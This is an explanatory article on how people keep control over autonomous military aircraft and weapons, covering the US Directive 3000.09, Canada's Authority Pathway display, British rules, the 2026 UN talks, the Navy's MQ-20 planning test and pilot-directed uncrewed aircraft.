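- An operator-supervised system is an autonomous system that an operator can stop before it does unacceptable damage.

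An aircraft that flies itself but attacks only what its operator selects is therefore semi-autonomous. The category also depends on how a military uses the equipment. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone says a person carries out its strikes, but some analysts concluded from a 2021 UN report on Libya that it had attacked without a data link to anyone. The manufacturer disputes this.

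### From detection to abort

An attack passes through several decisions, and the operator needs different information for each.

| Step | What the operator needs to see | What the decision covers |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The picture and its age, and why the software marked the object | Whether to keep watching |
| Identification | Evidence from a second source, other things the object could be, and nearby civilians and friendly forces | What this object is, at this moment |
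| Approval | The rules of engagement in force, the expected harm to civilians and the planned weapon | One target, a group, or a type of target within an area and period |
| Release | That the target is the same one and the conditions of the approval still hold | One weapon, or the number approved |
| Abort | The last moment when an abort can work, and where the weapon would go instead | This attack only, so another attempt needs a new decision |

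Rules of engagement are a military's instructions to its units on when they may use force. They can be stricter than the law and can change during a flight.

The abort step has its own time budget. Suppose the weapon takes 30 seconds to reach the truck and a car turns onto the road. The video is delayed by 1 second, the operator needs 6 seconds to recognise the car and decide, the command takes 1 second to arrive, and the weapon needs 5 seconds to turn towards empty ground. These delays total 13 seconds, so an abort can save the car only if the car appears in the first 17 seconds. As with a veto, the countdown should end when a command can no longer work, which here is 6 seconds before impact. Some weapons accept no commands after release, so the operator can abort only before firing.

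### What a single approval covers

The narrowest approval covers one truck. A group approval might cover three launchers parked together, and the widest might cover any launcher of that model in the valley during the next hour.

Under Directive 3000.09, the first two are compatible with a semi-autonomous weapon, but the third is not. A "specific target group" must be a particular set of targets, such as one formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank does not qualify, because software would then have to identify which objects are tanks of that model.

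Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its last known position, an area of more than 300 square kilometres. That area may also contain other tanks and vehicles that look like tanks. If the drones attack the wrong vehicles, it is unclear, according to Just Security, whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

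One remedy is to make approval valid only while the aircraft tracks each tank continuously. If it loses track of one, it must request approval again. This limits the attack to the objects a person looked at, but the aircraft will waste many flights against an enemy who hides well.

When an operator approves attacks on any launcher in an area for a set period, nobody checks each target for mistakes before the attack. If 200 ordinary trucks pass through the area in that period and the software mistakes 1% of them for launchers, it will mark two trucks as targets. An operator who approved each attack separately might notice one or both mistakes.

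### Canada's Authority Pathway

Canada's defence research agency designed a display called the Authority Pathway to guide crews through these decisions. The work supported the purchase of a large uncrewed aircraft and began with a simulator that has places for a pilot, a camera operator and four intelligence analysts.

Several of the six crew members in a preliminary trial often lost situation awareness because they did not know the system well. They also failed to consider the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict when attacking targets. Afterwards, they suggested that an automated aid might help.

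The Authority Pathway shows every step of an attack, with completed steps in green and the rest in orange. Once the crew has found a possible target, it goes through this sequence:

1. The crew completes a checklist for positive identification.
2. The crew commander confirms the checklist and asks a higher authority for permission to respond with force.
3. The crew estimates the harm to civilians and plans the attack.
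4. The commander asks for permission to release the weapon.
5. If necessary, the crew marks the target with a laser, and then it releases the weapon.

Someone must keep the target in view throughout. The higher authority sees the same checklists and can grant a request, refuse it, or send it back with a note on what is missing. The two permissions are separate because the crew may learn more between them, for example that a truck is a launcher but is too close to a school.

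The software changes the checklist to fit the mission. For example, if the crew is watching a village and friendly troops nearby come under fire, different rules may apply, and the display is supposed to present them. Software can also warn of friendly forces or civilians near the target and propose a next step. A person still decides whether the area is clear and whether to authorise any proposed action.

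The trial is evidence that crews needed help, but it took place before the display existed, so it cannot show that the display provides that help. Better training on the simulator might also have solved part of the problem. A green box shows only that someone completed a step, so a crew prone to automation bias could complete every step in order with the wrong truck on the screen. To test the display, researchers would have to give it to only some crews, include targets that the rules forbid attacking, and count how often each group asked to attack them. They should also change the rules halfway through a mission, since a display that still showed the old rules would make mistakes more likely.

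### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". US diplomats said in a 2016 statement, cited by Just Security, that this was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that its supposed requirement for a human in the loop is a myth, although officials often describe the directive that way. The text supports his reading, because commanders can exercise judgement by deciding where and when to activate a weapon that then selects its own targets.

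The directive sets three requirements for the interface. Trained operators must readily understand it, for example because it clearly shows which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. It must give "transparent feedback on system status" and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. On the valley patrol, the screen would have to distinguish "marked, waiting for you" from "approved, about to fire", and the operator would need a known way to switch off automatic tracking. The directive gives no response times or error rates, so much depends on the tests each programme chooses. An operator who can deactivate a function may also still be unable to stop a weapon already in the air.

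Designers must limit attacks to a time and place consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot stay within those limits, it must stop or get the operator's input before continuing. Tests must be realistic, include an enemy who adapts, and check for unanticipated behaviour. The directive lists faulty interaction between people and machines as a cause of failure, alongside software errors, jamming and decoys.

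Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, twice:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations of the system, interface, procedures and training have shown it |
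| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed performance under realistic conditions |
| Later faults | The design minimises failures and their consequences | Engineers can reprogram the system quickly, and someone monitors it for changes |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The senior review is separate from the legal review. According to *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), the legal review assesses whether forces could use a weapon lawfully, the senior review assesses whether the weapon satisfies Pentagon policy, and testing establishes what it can do.

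Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review, so the valley patrol would be exempt as long as a person selected each target. It would still have to meet the requirements for human judgement, interfaces, testing and legal review. Weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or uncrewed aircraft by attacking objects such as incoming missiles are also exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them. So are autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. A commander who wanted the patrol aircraft to choose launchers by itself would need senior approval before changing the setting.

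The directive has gaps. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and the directive binds only the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in using armed drones, and urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. Just Security reads the directive as not currently authorising any fully autonomous offensive weapon, but the text only sets a procedure for approving such weapons and does not ban them.

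Software updates strain the procedure most. If new algorithms change a weapon so much that its earlier approval no longer covers it, the weapon needs both senior reviews again. Wood and Hamilton note that testing a retrained model can take longer than developing the next one. They want militaries to place legal and operational advisers inside companies, so that evidence for the reviews accumulates during development. This could reveal a confusing display while it is still cheap to change. However, the advisers would have no oversight power, so a company could ignore them.

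### Revisions since 2023

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June 2026, so the update was due by 3 September. On 23 September Wood and Hamilton still described the two-stage senior review as a current requirement. The rules described above come from the January 2023 text.

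The memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action as needed. This is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop, and an operator could have this ability without approving any attack beforehand.

Congress has considered putting some of the directive into law, which would prevent the Pentagon from changing those parts on its own. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Senate bill would require human judgment without specifying what that involves. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests with Congress. The House version would mainly require the Pentagon to update its own policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves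 AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* called final passage uncertain.

### British rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, from office software to weapons, and makes named senior officers responsible for how AI is used. It builds on a 2022 policy, which rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American standard, this phrase allows control through limits that people set beforehand.

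The Military Aviation Authority regulates the flying of military uncrewed aircraft. *Drone Regulations*, an April 2026 article by Dransfield, a Royal Navy captain, explains that the authority moved away from applying the rules for crewed aircraft to uncrewed ones. Its requirements now increase with risk, from hand-launched quadcopters to large, long-endurance reconnaissance aircraft. They also take into account that there is no one on board who could be killed.

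| | Directive 3000.09 | JSP 936 | Military Aviation Authority rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Autonomous functions in weapons | AI of every kind | Military flying |
| Main concern | Attacks on unintended targets | Whether AI is dependable and its use responsible | Accidents |
| An unarmed aircraft that flies itself | Not covered | Covered if it uses AI | Covered |

A small armed drone flying over empty ground could need relatively light aviation oversight because a crash would probably hurt no one, but a mistaken attack could kill civilians. British commanders therefore cannot treat approval to fly as evidence of control over the weapon. That evidence has to come from the work on AI and from the legal review of new weapons, which a treaty requires Britain to carry out. The United States has conducted such reviews as a matter of policy since 1974.

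### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. A group of government experts had until the end of 2026 to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", meaning the possible contents of an agreement.

The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the GGE on LAWS, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. This is close to the American definition and would not cover an aircraft that only flies itself. Participants found it harder to agree on human control. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports that early in 2026 some participants wanted to restore wording on predictability, traceability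 and reliability. One delegation wanted to prohibit any system that does not allow meaningful human control or context-appropriate human judgement and control.

The final session ended on 4 September. That day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats doubted the countries would agree. But they did agree. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair later confirmed that it had adopted its report by consensus. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at 128 and reported that campaigners were already accusing leading states of delay.

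The report is not a treaty and creates no new duties for drone crews. In a UN-transcribed statement, Turkey described the elements as a basis for further work under a mandate that the convention's Review Conference would determine. Reaching Critical Will's *Seventh CCW Review Conference* lists that meeting for 16–20 November 2026. Before the final session, Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to start negotiations on the basis of the draft. Because decisions require consensus, any of the remaining states, including the United States and Russia, can block negotiations.

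### Must a person approve each attack?

People who want a person to approve each attack argue that the situation can change between approval and attack. An hour after a commander approves attacks on launchers in a valley, a convoy of refugees may be passing through. The law requires attackers to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and the commander could not have weighed harm to refugees who had not yet arrived. Supporters also argue that approval close to the attack makes it clear who is responsible. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the Senate provisions, told NOTUS that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm".

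Their opponents reply that operators in war do not always have enough time or a working link. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile. An enemy can jam an aircraft's link, and a rule that makes every attack depend on that link gives the enemy a reason to jam it. Forces also already use weapons that find and attack targets by themselves, such as Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s and attacks radar transmitters. On this view, the commander who limits a weapon to one kind of target, in one area, for a short time has made the decision that matters. Such a commander may understand the situation better than an operator who looks at a blurred picture and approves the attack by reflex.

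Jamming is a limited argument for autonomous target selection, because a person can choose the target and let the aircraft complete the attack without a link. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with quadcopters whose operators selected the targets on screen. According to Just Security, the drones had software that could adjust their flight path after losing the signal. The problem is harder when an aircraft loses its link before anyone has chosen a target. It can then return with its weapons locked and miss the attack, or select a target itself.

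Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, imagines two F-35A fighters that lose most of their communications on the way to attack a fortified site. The pilots weigh their fuel, the threats and the risk to civilians, and decide to continue. Once released, their missiles guide themselves to the target. The example shows how prior authorisation can work when headquarters is out of reach, but it relies on pilots who can still call off the attack, and an uncrewed aircraft that has lost its link has no one to make that decision.

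Prior limits are a better substitute for individual approval when the area is small, the period is short and the target is hard to confuse with anything civilian. A missile flying at a warship meets all of these conditions, and the crew could die if they hold fire. A truck on a public road can meet any of them only briefly. The American exemptions for supervised defensive weapons follow a similar logic, since they cover attacks on objects but not on people. Supervision can still be unreliable when there is little time to act. The Patriot crews had only seconds to use their veto, and they shot down friendly aircraft.

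### The Navy's MQ-20 test

Limits set before a flight work only if the aircraft's instructions match what the commander meant. On 10 September 2026, at a sea range in California, the US Navy tested new software, called CAMP, for producing these instructions. Ryan (2026), in *Navy Tests Mission Planning for Autonomous Aircraft*, reports that planners set out each aircraft's role, timing, authorities and limitations in the Navy's usual planning system. CAMP then translated the plan into instructions for an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet that stood in for future autonomous aircraft. The test covered planning, the flight and a review of the results.

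The Navy wants CAMP to work with many types of aircraft, so that planners do not have to rewrite each plan in a different format. That should reduce copying errors, but it makes translating plans into each aircraft's format a critical step. If a planner writes "do not cross the river before 10:15 without permission" and the translation drops the last two words, the aircraft might wait until 10:15 even after receiving permission. If it drops "before 10:15", the aircraft might still be waiting for permission long after 10:15. In both cases, the planner would still see the correct plan. A safer station would translate the aircraft's instructions back into plain language or draw them on a map, and ask the planner to confirm them.

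Ryan's report shows that an aircraft carried out a plan that people had made. It does not describe what the planners saw, whether anyone could change the authorities in flight, or what would have happened if the plan had contained a mistake. It also does not mention weapons, so the test provides no evidence about approving an attack.

### Command from another cockpit

Several air forces want fighter pilots to direct uncrewed combat aircraft flying nearby. Visser describes how this might work with Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat in a hypothetical attack on air defences. A new radar appears, and a Ghost Bat recommends changing the formation and pointing its sensors elsewhere. The mission commander, in an F-35A, checks the recommendation against the plan, sets limits and lets the Ghost Bats make the small manoeuvres themselves, but keeps authority over weapons.

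A pilot flying nearby can control the uncrewed aircraft over a short direct link and may know more about the battle than a distant operator. But the pilot must also fly their own aircraft, has little space for another display and may have to evade a missile. If the same button accepts a change of formation and an attack, a hurried pilot could approve an attack when they meant to approve a change of formation. The two requests should look different and require different actions. Visser suggests displays that show how confident the software is, along with repeated training and aircraft that behave consistently.

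There is little public evidence about real cockpit interfaces. In November 2025 General Atomics and its partners announced that an F-22 pilot had directed an MQ-20 in flight using a tablet. This shows that a fighter can carry the equipment and that the pilot's commands can reach the MQ-20. To judge the pilot's control over weapons, outsiders would also need to know what an attack request looks like, how long pilots take to answer it, how often they approve a wrong one, and how many aircraft they can direct while defending themselves.

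If the enemy shoots down the fighter controlling the uncrewed aircraft, another pilot could take over, but would have to learn quickly which attacks the first had approved. If no one takes over, the uncrewed aircraft could fly home, but someone has to decide before take-off whether the first pilot's approvals would still apply.
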